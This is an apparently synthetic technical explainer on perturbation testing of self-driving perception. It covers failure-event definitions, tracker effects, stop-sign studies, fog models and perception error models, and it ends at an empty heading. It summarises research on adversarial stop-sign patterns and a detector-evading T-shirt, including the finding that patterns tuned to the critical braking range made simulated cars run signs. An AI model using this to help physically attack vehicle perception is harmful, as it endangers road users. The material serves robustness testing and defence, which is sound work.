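# Estimating how often driving perception fails when its inputs vary: random and adversarial perturbation testing

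## What a perturbation test measures

A self-driving car's perception system is the software that turns camera, LiDAR (laser ranging) and radar data into objects, signs and positions. These data vary constantly because of rain, glare, dirt on a lens and electrical noise in a sensor, and a sticker on a road sign can change them too. Such a change to the system's input is a perturbation. A perturbation is natural if weather, light, dirt or a sensor fault could cause it unintentionally, and adversarial if someone chose it to make the system fail.

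In a perturbation test, engineers make many changes to the perception system's inputs, mostly in simulation, and count how often the system fails. If they draw the changes at random with stated probabilities, they can use the count to estimate the failure rate, which is the probability of failure per camera frame, per mile, per hour or per encounter (one complete approach to an object or sign). Most of the difficulty comes from very rare failures, which ordinary testing misses but a large fleet eventually experiences.

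### From a camera image to the brakes

A car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) moves about 67 centimetres between frames if its camera records 20 frames a second. Each frame goes to an object detector, a neural network that draws boxes around the things in the image and gives each box a label and a confidence score. The sign's width in pixels doubles each time the distance halves, and beyond a certain range the sign is too small for the detector to find.

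Before the car brakes, a tracker links detections across frames, so a single false or missed box has little effect. For example, the tracker in Baidu Apollo, an industry-grade driving system, starts to track an object after four consecutive detections and drops it only after six consecutive misses (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*). A planner then works out where the car should stop, and a controller turns the plan into braking.

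If the car is not tracking the sign while it still has room to stop, it will cross the line even if the detector finds the sign later. A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At 30 mph, this is 15 metres under hard braking (6 metres per second squared) and 26 metres under gentler braking (3.4 metres per second squared).

A small change can enter at nearly any point along this path: on the sign itself, in the air in front of it (fog, low sun), on the lens, in the sensor, or in the data that one stage passes to the next. A change that makes a detector miss a sign may not change how the car drives. Wang and colleagues printed stop signs with altered patterns from earlier research and filmed them on a real road. They measured how often four detectors missed the signs at each distance, then dropped detections at the same rates in a driving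 simulator. The most effective pattern had an average success rate of 71.2% against its detector. Yet in ten runs per condition, no simulated car crossed the stop line at any speed at which it stopped properly for a clean sign.

Part of the explanation is that 71.2% overstates the attack's effect. It is an average over nine distance bands out to 45 metres, and in the five farthest bands the same detector never found the unaltered sign either. Averaged the same way, the detector missed the unaltered sign about 66% of the time.

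The tracker explains much of the rest. An altered sign lowered the detection rate of another detector, YOLOv3, from 100% to 90.4% at distances of 15 to 20 metres. At a miss rate of 9.6%, the probability of six misses in a row is just under one in a million if the misses are independent. They were roughly independent in the simulator, because the software dropped detections at random. On a road, glare or a sticker persists from one frame to the next, so misses probably come in runs and the real probability could be much higher. Patterns that the same team designed around the braking distance did make the car run the sign.

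This pipeline varies between cars. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a move from many specialised modules to fewer, larger models, with a separate layer that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo's cars combine cameras, which can read signs, with LiDAR, which measures 3D shape, and radar, which can see through heavy rain or fog. They also use a detailed map as another input. A car with such a map might stop at a permanent stop sign that its camera missed.

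*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that stop signs blow over in the wind, some intersections lack the sign they should have, and no detector finds every sign. A driving system would therefore need a fallback for missed signs even if nobody tampered with them. Because a fallback can prevent a crash when perception fails, the perception failure rate is only one factor in the crash rate, and the two can differ by a lot.

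### The four parts of a test

A failure rate means little unless four things come with it:

- The system under test. This may be a detector alone, usually on recorded images (a model-level test), or the whole chain in a simulator where the car's own braking changes what it sees next (a closed-loop test). The choice also fixes what counts as a perturbation. For a detector it is a changed image; for a tracker it can be a dropped detection, as in the stop-sign experiment.
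- The distribution of driving scenes, meaning which roads, speeds, times of day and surrounding traffic the test includes, and how often each comes up.
- The perturbation distribution, meaning the stated probabilities with which the test draws each perturbation. These may depend on the scene, since low sun does not occur at midnight.
- The failure event, meaning the precisely defined outcome that the test counts as a failure, such as "the front of the car passes the stop line without the car having stopped".

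*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) uses nearly the same elements: a system, an environment, random disturbances and a safety property the system should satisfy. It holds the environment fixed and treats only the disturbances as random. Keeping scenes and perturbations separate is useful for driving because evidence about scenes tends to come from driving logs, and evidence about perturbations from weather records or sensor measurements.

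With the four parts in place, the failure rate is

$$p_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim Q(\cdot \mid s)}\big[\,\mathbf{1}\{f(s,\delta) \in F\}\,\big]\,\Big]$$

Here *s* is a scene, *P* is the distribution of scenes, δ is a perturbation, and *Q*(· | *s*) is the distribution of perturbations for scene *s*. The system under test is *f*, and *f*(*s*, δ) is the outcome when *f* is run on scene *s* with perturbation δ. *F* is the set of outcomes that count as the failure event. The symbol **1**{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Each 𝔼 is an average over random draws.

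The formula takes the share of perturbations drawn for one scene that end in failure, then averages that share over scenes. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) gave this double average for image classifiers in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, counting a wrong label as a failure. They also observed that a small subset of the inputs usually contributes most of the total.

Suppose, for example, that 90% of encounters take place in clear daylight, where the system fails once in ten million, and 10% on wet nights, where it fails once in a hundred thousand. The overall failure rate is 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1.1 in a million, and wet nights account for more than nine tenths of it. If the tester had assumed 5% wet nights instead, the estimated rate would have fallen by almost half with no change to the car. The rate depends on *P* and *Q* as well as the system, so it is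 hard to interpret without them.

### Whether any input fails, and how many do

Researchers put two rather different questions to such a system. Worst-case robustness concerns whether the output stays correct under *every* perturbation of a given size. The set might be, for example, all images in which no pixel's brightness differs from the original by more than 1/255 of the full range. One failing image anywhere in the set settles the matter. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that the output stays correct under a randomly drawn perturbation. For a single input *x* with correct label *y*, it is

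$$PR(x) = \Pr_{\delta \sim Q(\cdot \mid x)}\big[f(x+\delta) = y\big]$$

and 1 − *PR*(*x*) is the share of perturbed inputs that fail. Averaged over scenes, that share is the failure rate above, with a wrong output as the failure event.

Papers differ on what makes an output "correct". *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) compares the perturbed output with the original output, while *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the true label, as the formula here does. The difference matters for driving because a detector that misses a stop sign in both the clean and the noisy image would count as robust if its output were compared only with the original output.

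The case for measuring a probability goes back largely to Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. Their example is a neural network that classifies objects in the path of an autonomous vehicle. Training is unlikely to eliminate every failing input, and even if it did, the network would probably be too large for anyone to prove it. The manufacturer still has to decide whether the vehicle is safe to deploy, and knowing only whether a failing input exists helps very little with that decision. A network that fails under one noise pattern in ten and one that fails under one in ten billion would both be classed as not robust in a worst-case test. Most applications tolerate some risk, so it is enough to show that the probability of failure is below a threshold.

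The 2018 argument about size still seems to hold for a full-size driving detector in fog, although proof methods have improved a lot since then, when they could not handle common image classifiers. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on a contest whose problems include an image classifier with 138 million parameters and a set of traffic-sign classifiers. They still describe neural network verification as an open problem, and the contest problems closest to driving are small. The object detector is a cut-down YOLOv2 that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, and another problem involves camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre.

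The statistical approach has costs, which Webb and colleagues set out themselves. If a test finds a failing input, that input is proof that the system can fail. If it finds none, the tester has only statistical evidence that failures are rare. In one of their experiments, on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, formal proof had already shown that 172 safety properties could be violated. Plain random sampling with ten billion draws per property found no violation for eight of them. (Their own method, which reaches rare failures in stages, found all 172.)

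Deliberate attacks are harder for this approach to handle, because someone who designs a sticker does not draw it from *Q*. The failing inputs may be so improbable under *Q* that random draws would almost never include them. They may even have probability zero, in which case the measured failure rate is zero even though the attack works. Webb and colleagues concede that where an effective adversary exists, the distance to the nearest failing input may matter more than how common such inputs are.

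Which measure to use depends on where the perturbations come from. For fog and sensor noise, the share of failing inputs is close to what an engineer wants to know, and a worst-case answer is too strict to help. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) places probabilistic robustness, meaning robustness to most perturbations instead of all, between average accuracy and worst-case robustness. Across 229 trained models, Zhang and colleagues found that training against worst-case perturbations usually raised probabilistic robustness as well, while methods aimed only at probabilistic robustness did less for the worst case. These results describe the effects of training and don't provide a way to calculate one kind of robustness from the other.

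### Rare failures and large fleets

If a system fails in one encounter out of a million, a test of 10,000 simulated encounters will end without a failure 99% of the time. That result would look the same as one from a system a thousand times safer.

The difference soon shows up on the road. Waymo's cars add about 50 million autonomous miles a quarter, or nearly four million a week, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). If they met one stop sign per mile, which is a guess, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about four times a week, or 200 times a year. Waymo writes of "the one in a million events we navigate on a weekly basis". In October 2026 Sundar Pichai, CEO of Waymo's parent company Alphabet, put the fleet's total at over 300 million miles, as reported in 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). Over that distance, an event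 that happens once in a million miles has happened about 300 times on average.

Most perception failures may do no harm, because the map or another sensor compensates or the intersection is empty. Zhao makes the general point that safety is a property of the whole system, including its redundancy and fail-safes, so a failure rate for one model cannot establish whether the system is safe. But working out how many failures the fallbacks must catch requires knowing how often perception fails.

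To measure how often driving perception fails when its inputs vary, a tester first defines what counts as a failure and which perturbations to test, including altered signs, and then calculates how many trials the target failure rate requires. Often that is more trials than the tester can run, in which case they need sampling methods that find rare failures with fewer trials. The tester then has to consider how well the estimate applies to deliberate attacks and to real roads, and whether it can support a decision to release the car.

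## Deciding what counts as a failure

A camera recording 20 frames a second on a car travelling at 30 mph captures about 67 frames of a stop sign over the last 45 metres. Suppose the detector misses the sign in nine of those frames, the tracker loses it once and finds it again, and the car stops 20 centimetres past the line at an empty junction. A tester would record nine failures if counting missed frames, one if counting lost tracks, and none if counting collisions.

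The usual choices run from a single frame to a crash:

| Failure event | What the test needs | What it is good for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong frame: the detector misses or mislabels an object in one image | Labelled images | Comparing detectors, and finding the distances and weather in which one is weak | Whether errors come singly or in runs |
| Lost track: the tracker drops a real object or never picks it up | Video in its original order, and the car's own tracker | Finding which runs of errors get past the tracker | Whether the object mattered at that moment |
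| Missed encounter: the car is not tracking the object while it can still stop | Complete approaches and a braking distance | Estimating how often perception fails when the car depends on it | Maps and other fallbacks that might still stop the car |
| Broken traffic rule, such as crossing a stop line | A closed-loop test | Judging perception, planning and fallbacks together | How dangerous the violation was |
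| Crash | A closed-loop test with other road users | Measuring the harm itself | Near misses; the rate also depends heavily on the simulated traffic |

Even when failure means breaking a rule, the definition must specify what counts as breaking it. *AdROD* (2026), which describes a defence against altered signs, sorts simulated approaches into safe stops (before the line), marginal stops (on the line or slightly past it) and missed stops (the car never brakes for the sign). Counting marginal stops as failures could raise the failure rate a lot.

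A failure rate also needs a denominator. A car that fails at one stop sign in 10,000 and meets one sign per mile fails once in 10,000 miles, or once in about 330 hours at 30 mph. If its camera records 2,400 frames per mile, that is one failure in 24 million frames. Converting between these figures takes only the speed, the frame rate and the number of signs per mile. Converting a count of frames with errors into a count of missed signs is much harder, because it depends on how the errors cluster.

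### From missed frames to a missed encounter

*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) gives the example of an automatic braking system whose detector is 99% accurate. The car crashes only if the detector misses an obstacle for a full second, which is 20 frames. If the frames are independent, the probability of this is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, so a tester would expect to run 10⁴⁰ simulations before seeing one crash.

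Now suppose that one encounter in 10,000 has a lasting cause, such as glare, that spoils every frame. With *c* as the share of such encounters, *q* as the miss rate per frame in all the others and *k* as the number of consecutive misses that causes the failure, the rate per encounter is

$$p_{\text{encounter}} = c + (1-c)\,q^{k}$$

With *c* = 10⁻⁴, *q* = 0.01 and *k* = 20, this comes to 10⁻⁴, which is 36 orders of magnitude higher than before. Yet the detector's accuracy per frame falls only from 99% to 98.99%, a drop that would be hard to detect in a frame-level test. Improving the detector to 99.9% in ordinary conditions would not help, because nearly all the failures come from the glare.

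Most real causes probably fall between independent errors and errors that spoil a whole encounter. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) represents misses with a two-state Markov chain. In each frame the detector either sees the object or misses it, and the chance of switching depends only on the current state. The tester sets the overall detection rate and the average length of a gap, or run of missed frames, separately. If the overall miss rate is 1% and an average gap lasts *L* frames, the probability of missing 20 given frames in a row is 0.01 × (1 − 1/*L*)¹⁹. This is about 2 in 100 million when gaps average two frames, and about 1.4 in a thousand when they average ten frames, or half a second.

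The same issue affects the crash probability that Innes and Ramamoorthy estimated for their simulated braking system, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. They multiplied per-frame detection probabilities that depended on the other vehicle's type, position, angle and how much of it was hidden. They note that time of day, weather and reflections also affect detection. These conditions persist across frames, so leaving them out could make the estimate far too low.

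A test can detect this dependence only if it keeps frames in order and lets each cause last as long as it would on the road. Dirt on a lens should stay for the whole approach, while electrical noise can change with every frame.

### Stop signs in a simulated car

In their stop-sign experiment, Wang and colleagues measured failures both per frame and per stop. They tested three published methods for making a stop sign hard to detect (RP2, SIB and FTE) in five combinations of method and detector. Lacking the original code, they rebuilt RP2 and FTE and used sign images from the SIB team. Their version of RP2 fooled its detector in 61.0% of frames within 30 feet, close to the 63.5% in the original work.

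The team filmed the printed signs with a phone from 45 metres down to 4 metres, where the stop line leaves the camera's view. They kept the phone in the driving lane, with the sign at the roadside, whereas earlier researchers had moved the camera straight towards the sign. They collected at least 400 frames in each of nine distance bands. In the simulator, a tracker, a planner from Baidu Apollo and a standard controller ran on the detections left after the random deletions.

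The five combinations hid the sign in 5.2% to 71.2% of frames on average, but the car committed no violations with any of them at 25, 30 or 35 mph. Each condition had ten runs, which can rule out only violation rates above about one in four. In every case, the tracker was already following the sign before the car reached the last point where it could brake in time.

The team then redesigned RP2 and FTE to reflect how a car approaches a sign. The older methods trained the pattern on sign sizes drawn evenly from a range. For a camera with focal length *f*, a sign of width *W* at distance *D* has an image of width *w* = *Wf*/*D*. At constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign appears at width *w* is therefore proportional to 1/*w*², so the sign appears small in far more frames than it appears large. The redesigned methods draw sizes in that proportion. They also train only on the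 distances that matter, from the shortest braking distance to the farthest point at which the detector can find a clean sign.

"Critical range" is the team's term for the distances at which a miss can affect the stop. The clean-sign figures in the table are averages of the rates the team measured.

| Detector and method | Frames missed, all distances (clean / original / redesigned) | Frames missed, critical range (clean / original / redesigned) | Runs past the line, original | Runs past the line, redesigned |
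|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, RP2 | 66% / 71% / 88% | 32% / 33% / 85% | 0% at 25 mph | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLOv3, FTE | 44% / 53% / 70% | 22% / 34% / 66% | 0% at 25 and 30 mph | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| YOLOv5, FTE | 26% / 41% / 62% | 10% / 27% / 57% | 0% at 25, 30 and 35 mph | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

In the critical range, the original RP2 sign was barely harder to detect than a clean one. The redesign raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points on average, compared with 20 points for the first change alone and 28 for the second alone. The 10% result for YOLOv5 also required smoothing the pattern.

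Frame-level success is a poor way to rank these attacks by how dangerous they are. The original RP2 sign fooled its detector in 71% of frames but caused no violations. The redesigned FTE sign fooled YOLOv5 in 62% of frames and made the car run the sign in 80% to 100% of trials at 30 and 35 mph. This isn't a clean comparison, because the detectors differ.

The table omits YOLOv2 above 25 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph because the team compared only speeds at which the car reliably stopped for a clean sign. Their summary of the first experiment lists zero violations at those speeds. Omitting the other cases makes sense for judging an attack, but a tester who wants a failure rate should keep them, since a car that runs a clean sign has also failed.

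The zeros also depend on how hard the car brakes. At 35 mph, with braking at 6 metres per second squared, the original FTE sign caused no violations under any of three tracker settings. With gentler braking at 3.4 metres per second squared, it caused violations in 20%, 50% and 40% of runs. The car then needs 36 metres to stop, and at that distance YOLOv5 detects even a clean sign in only about a quarter of frames, so some of those violations may come from the detector's short range and not from the pattern.

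In *SoK*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) surveyed 53 papers on the security of AI in self-driving cars and found that few had tested a whole driving system. In a case study, they ran three stop-sign attacks in a simulator at 10 to 30 mph, varying the light and weather for two of them. Two of the attacks never caused a violation. The third, ShapeShifter, made the car run the sign every time at 10 mph and never at 15 mph or above.

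ShapeShifter hid the sign in 91.3% of frames within 10 metres at 10 mph, and in all of them at 20 to 30 mph. Yet the car ran the sign only at 10 mph. The tracker drops a sign only after 40 consecutive misses, which takes two seconds. At 10 mph the car travels 9 metres in that time and needs 3 metres to brake, so the tracker can lose the sign before braking starts. At 30 mph the car travels 27 metres in two seconds and needs 26 metres to brake, so the attack would have to work without a break from more than 50 metres away.

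The 10 mph runs also contain evidence that misses cluster, including a stretch of 50 consecutive frames with no detection. If frames were independent, with a miss rate of 91.3%, any given stretch of 50 would have only about a 1% chance of being all misses.

One version of the system combined the camera's detections with signs stored on a map, and with that version the car also stopped when tested at 10 mph. A tester would call that run a failure if they were counting lost camera tracks, but not if they were counting broken rules.

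### When frame errors do change the driving

Frame errors can still cause collisions when a system uses a tracker. Wang and colleagues also simulated pedestrians wearing a T-shirt with a published pattern that hides people from detectors. They used the pattern unchanged, and the shirt led to collisions in about 47% of runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds. The rate ranged from zero for two of the detectors at 25 mph to 100% for YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph.

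Systems without a separate tracker may also be more exposed. End-to-end driving models turn camera images directly into driving commands or a path. In closed-loop tests of such models, *AD²* (2026) reports that disturbing only some of the frames made the driving significantly worse. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) describes pedestrians who carry patterns that a detector mistakes for a stop sign, but in several tests the car did not stop despite a high rate of false detections. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the results of Wang and colleagues as a central reason to run closed-loop tests on physical hardware. Simulations like these do not establish how production cars respond.

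If a closed-loop test is impractical to run for every change to a detector, the tester needs another way to relate frame errors to crashes. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) point out in *The missing link* that safety arguments often skip this step. They cite a template that claims there will be at most 89 crashes per million miles and that a detector succeeds on 87% of images containing traffic lights, but gives no argument connecting the two claims.

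Their solution is to list "hazardous misperception patterns". Each one pairs a driving scenario with the sequences of errors that would cause a dangerous action in it. For a car waiting to turn left, the pattern might be missing an oncoming vehicle for long enough to begin the turn. In simplified form, their bound on crashes caused by perception is

$$P(\text{crash}) \le \sum_i P(\text{scenario}_i)\; P(\text{pattern}_i \mid \text{scenario}_i)\; P(\text{crash} \mid \text{scenario}_i, \text{pattern}_i)$$

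The first factor can come from driving records, the second from perception tests and the third from a simulator. A new detector changes only the second factor, so the tester has to repeat only the perception tests. The bound holds only if the list covers every dangerous pattern, which is hard to establish.

In the stopped-car scenario in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops the car ahead after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. A perception test for that scenario should therefore count runs of 14 misses.

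For other scenarios, a simulator can find the number. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) deleted one vehicle at a time from the planner's input for a whole run. If this caused a collision, they repeatedly shortened the gap in detections, first from one end and then from the other, to find a much shorter gap that still caused a collision. They then restored detections at random within that gap, keeping only changes that raised the perception score and still ended in a collision. The resulting perception outputs scored very well on a standard detection benchmark but still caused collisions. They also tried a score that penalises the longest unbroken gap, because a tracker usually smooths over flickering detections.

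### Failure criteria based on stopping distance

A simpler approach is to require that the car find the sign while it still has room to stop. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US standards institute NIST, calculate that distance in metres as

$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250\,f}$$

where *s* is the speed in kilometres per hour, *r* is the reaction time in seconds and *f* is the friction between tyres and road. The first term is the distance covered before braking starts, and the second is the braking distance. At 30 mph with a one-second reaction, the car needs about 26 metres on dry asphalt (*f* = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (*f* = 0.25).

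The team ran five detectors on the same simulated images and averaged their confidence that a stop sign was present, counting any confidence below 0.20 as zero. The average had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign and stay at or above that level as the car came closer. It could still reach 0.75 if one detector missed the sign completely, but not if two did, because the average could then be at most 0.6.

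The first set of tests had 972 combinations of cloud, rain, fog, sun position and obstruction. Among the weather settings, fog and a low sun reduced performance the most. In clear weather, a parked ambulance that partly hid the sign kept the average near zero at 25.55 metres, and the average passed 0.75 only within about 13.5 metres. On a rainy night with the same ambulance, the average rose to 0.68, fell to 0.55 and then passed 0.75 at about 12.5 metres.

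The team also made two drives in a real car, with a person partly blocking the sign. At 25 mph, average confidence was still zero at the stopping distance of about 19 metres. At 10 mph, it passed 0.75 at around 28 metres, dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at around 10 metres and recovered by 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of 6. The second drive fails the test because the confidence did not hold. Whether a car would have stopped depends on its tracker. The dip covered about 2 metres and lasted roughly half a second, or ten frames at 20 frames a second. Apollo's tracker would drop a sign after six misses, while the one Shen and colleagues used would keep it.

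A criterion like this takes less work to apply than a closed-loop test and is much more informative than frame accuracy, but the result depends on the distance chosen. The car that Wang and colleagues simulated could stop from 30 mph in 15 metres, because it braked hard and their figure has no separate reaction time. The NIST criterion uses 25.55 metres, so it would count a failure if the detectors first became confident at 20 metres, even though that car could still stop in time. The criterion is too lenient on wet roads, because the NIST team kept this dry-road distance in its rainy scenarios. The team says that its confidence thresholds suit this scenario and are not a general safety standard.

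To estimate a failure rate, it would make more sense to calculate the stopping distance for each scene from the car's reaction time, its normal braking and the road's friction. The tester can then check whether the car's tracker is following the sign at that distance and continues to follow it until the car stops.

### Scores for near misses

All of these criteria give a yes or a no. That is enough to estimate a failure rate by direct sampling, but it doesn't help find failures when they are very rare. Innes and Ramamoorthy saw no crashes in 10,000 ordinary simulations of their braking system. Sampling methods for rare failures need a measure of which of those runs came closest to a crash, so that they can generate more like them.

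They need a safety margin, meaning a number that shrinks as a run gets closer to failure and turns negative when it fails. For collisions, the obvious choice is the smallest distance between the two vehicles during the run. Innes and Ramamoorthy write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time:

$$\square_{[0,T]}\big(\lVert x_{\text{car}} - x_{\text{other}} \rVert \ge 2\big)$$

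The square means "at every moment from 0 to *T*", so the two positions must always be at least 2 metres apart. (They measure from the camera behind the windscreen to the back of the other vehicle, so the gap between the bumpers is smaller.) The usual score for an "always" statement is its worst moment:

$$r = \min_{0 \le t \le T}\big(\lVert x_{\text{car}}(t) - x_{\text{other}}(t) \rVert - 2\big)$$

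A run in which the vehicles get no closer than 2.4 metres scores 0.4, and one in which their closest distance is 1.5 metres scores −0.5. The same language can express rules with several parts, such as stopping before a line and staying there until the junction is clear.

Innes and Ramamoorthy scored the same rule in three ways, using the worst moment, a kind of average over time, and a smoothed minimum. From the same 10,000 runs, the worst-moment score selected the one with the closest approach, while the averaging score selected one that did not get quite as close but stayed close for longer. The search proceeded differently under each score, but the final estimates were similar, between 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. The choice of score could matter more with fewer simulations.

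For stop signs, a useful margin is the distance at which the tracker last picked up the sign, minus the braking distance. It shrinks steadily as detection gets later. It turns negative when an encounter is missed, even if the car breaks no rule, so a car that stops only because of its map would still count as a failure. The distance between the stopped car and the line is less useful, because in the system that Shen and colleagues built, the planner starts braking at a fixed distance from any sign that the car is tracking. A car that picks up the sign at 40 metres stops in the same place and gets the same score as one that picks it up just before the braking point, even though the second nearly failed.

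## Choosing natural perturbations and how often each occurs

After defining the failure event, a tester has to choose the natural perturbations and assign each a probability. Good software exists for producing the perturbations, but the probabilities are much harder to get, and published benchmarks mostly leave them out.

### The main families

| Family | Natural causes | How software produces it |
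|---|---|---|
| Camera noise | Too little light, a hot sensor | Add a random number to each pixel |
| Blur | Vehicle motion, vibration, poor focus | Average each pixel with its neighbours, along a line for motion or in a disc for poor focus |
| Light | Night, low sun, headlights, wrong exposure | Scale the brightness and clip it, or add a flare |
| Weather | Fog, rain, snow | Blend distant pixels with grey, or draw streaks and flakes |
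| Obstruction and distortion | Drops or dirt on the lens, a camera knocked out of position | Cover part of the image, or warp it |
| Compression | A limited data link inside the car | Save the image as a low-quality JPEG |
| Lost or added LiDAR points | Fog, rain, snow, sensor faults | Delete points, or scatter extra ones |
| Displaced LiDAR points | Measurement noise, calibration drift | Add a random offset to each point's coordinates |

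Perturbation settings are usually simple. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GWMDriveVLA*, halve the brightness, smear the image horizontally over 15 pixels, or add noise with a standard deviation of 25 on the 0–255 brightness scale. For LiDAR, Han, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, use fewer points, more points, coordinate noise, background clutter, rain and snow.

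Some natural perturbations leave the image sharp, so a list limited to noise, blur and weather would miss them. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 kinds of misleading pattern, such as shadows, reflections and tyre marks that look like lane lines. Lane detectors lost 5.27% in accuracy on average, and 7.20% with shadows, the worst kind.

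### A model of fog

Fog has unusually well-developed physics. In the simplest model, a LiDAR point at distance *d* survives with probability

$$P(\text{survives}) = e^{-\alpha d}$$

where α, the extinction coefficient, measures how dense the fog is. The software deletes each point at random with the remaining probability. For their simulated driving dataset, Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, use α = 0.018 per metre for light fog and 0.06 for dense fog. With those values, the surviving shares are:

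| | Point at 25 m | Point at 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| Light fog, α = 0.018 (visibility about 165 m) | 64% | 41% |
| Dense fog, α = 0.06 (visibility about 50 m) | 22% | 5% |

Visibility here is the distance at which an object keeps 5% of its clear-air contrast, so it equals ln(20)/α, or about 3/α.

A real LiDAR pulse crosses the fog twice, once on the way to an object and once on the way back. *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (2024) gives the share of light that gets through one way as *e*^(−α*d*), so the power that returns falls as *e*^(−2α*d*). In dense fog, 5% of the light survives the round trip to an object 25 metres away, and 0.25% survives at 50 metres. Whether the sensor still registers a point then depends on the surface, since a reflective sign sends back far more light than a black car.

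Fog also creates false points. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021) simulates this by comparing the weakened echo from the object with the echo from the fog. If the fog's echo is stronger, the method moves the point to the nearer distance where that echo peaks. Otherwise it leaves the point in place and lowers its intensity. It also adds noise to the new distances so that the false points don't all lie on an exact circle around the sensor. *Robo3D* (2023), a LiDAR benchmark, uses the same approach.

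The choice between deleting points independently and comparing echoes can change the failure rate a lot. Suppose a car 50 metres ahead returns 200 points in clear air. In dense fog, independent deletion leaves about ten points on average and removes all 200 only about four times in 100,000. If the software compares echoes instead, the points tend to disappear together, because points from one surface at one distance have similar strengths.

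Using an average density causes a similar problem. If half of all encounters have no fog and half have α = 0.06, a point at 50 metres survives 5% of the time in the foggy half. At the average density of 0.03, it would survive 22% of the time in every encounter, and the test might never produce the failure that occurs in the denser fog. Density also varies within a scene. *Fog-FWL* (2026) simulates fog as drifting patches in front of objects, so the sum of the density along the beam replaces α*d*.

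For a camera, the standard formula mixes each pixel's clear colour *J* with the colour of the fog *A*:

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\alpha d}$$

In dense fog, a pixel showing an object 25 metres away takes 22% of its value from the object and 78% from the fog. Software that adds fog to an image needs a distance for every pixel, which a simulator can supply. Panwar and colleagues leave radar data unchanged because radar's wavelength, about 4 millimetres, is at least a hundred times the size of a fog droplet.

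When a car combines sensors, the tester should apply the same fog to all of them at once. If the tester samples camera fog and LiDAR fog separately, one sensor will usually be clear when the other is not, and the test will understate how often both fail together.

### Where to inject the change

The tester can make the change in the rendered scene, in the raw sensor data or in the perception output.

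Zhang, Liu and colleagues edited 3D environments in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, before rendering the images, so a shadow stays fixed to the road as the car approaches. This suits closed-loop tests and any perturbation that depends on geometry. However, rendered images don't look much like real ones, so a detector may fail because of the rendering rather than the shadow. Rendering is also slow. Innes and Ramamoorthy estimate that it takes about ten times as long.

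Perturbing raw sensor data lets engineers test with real images. It is the easiest way to test a detector by itself, and it lets them compare the same scene with and without the perturbation. Recordings made in real fog rarely allow this, since the light and traffic also change. But a recording of a dry road with added rain still shows dry tarmac, no spray from the lorry ahead and drivers who have not slowed down. A recording also doesn't change when the car brakes. Engineers can avoid this last problem by altering the live sensor data of a moving car, as in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026).

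The third option uses no images. The tester takes the simulator's list of true object positions and removes, moves or invents objects before the list reaches the planner. Closed-loop runs then need very little compute, but the tester has to know how often fog or glare would cause each error.

### Perception error models

A perception error model takes facts about an object, such as its distance and how much of it is hidden, and returns the probability that the detector will find it. In each simulated frame, the software draws a random number and uses this probability to decide whether to pass the object to the planner.

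Innes and Ramamoorthy built the model for their braking system from KITTI, a set of real street images. They ran the detector on the images, recorded whether it found each of 37,498 labelled objects, and trained a small neural network to predict the result from 14 input values. Given one object that the detector found and one that it missed, the model assigns the higher probability to the found one about 78% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. The inputs therefore explain part of the detector's behaviour, with a good deal left over. (They went on to use the model to steer simulations towards crashes.)

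The KITTI labels do not record the weather, so to account for fog, a tester would have to run the detector on images with known values of α and give the model α as another input. Otherwise, the model would produce the same errors in simulated fog as in clear weather.

The model also starts from objects that exist, so it cannot produce false detections, and the car never brakes for something that isn't there. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, point out this limitation in earlier error models and inject false objects directly.

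### False perceptions at a simulated junction

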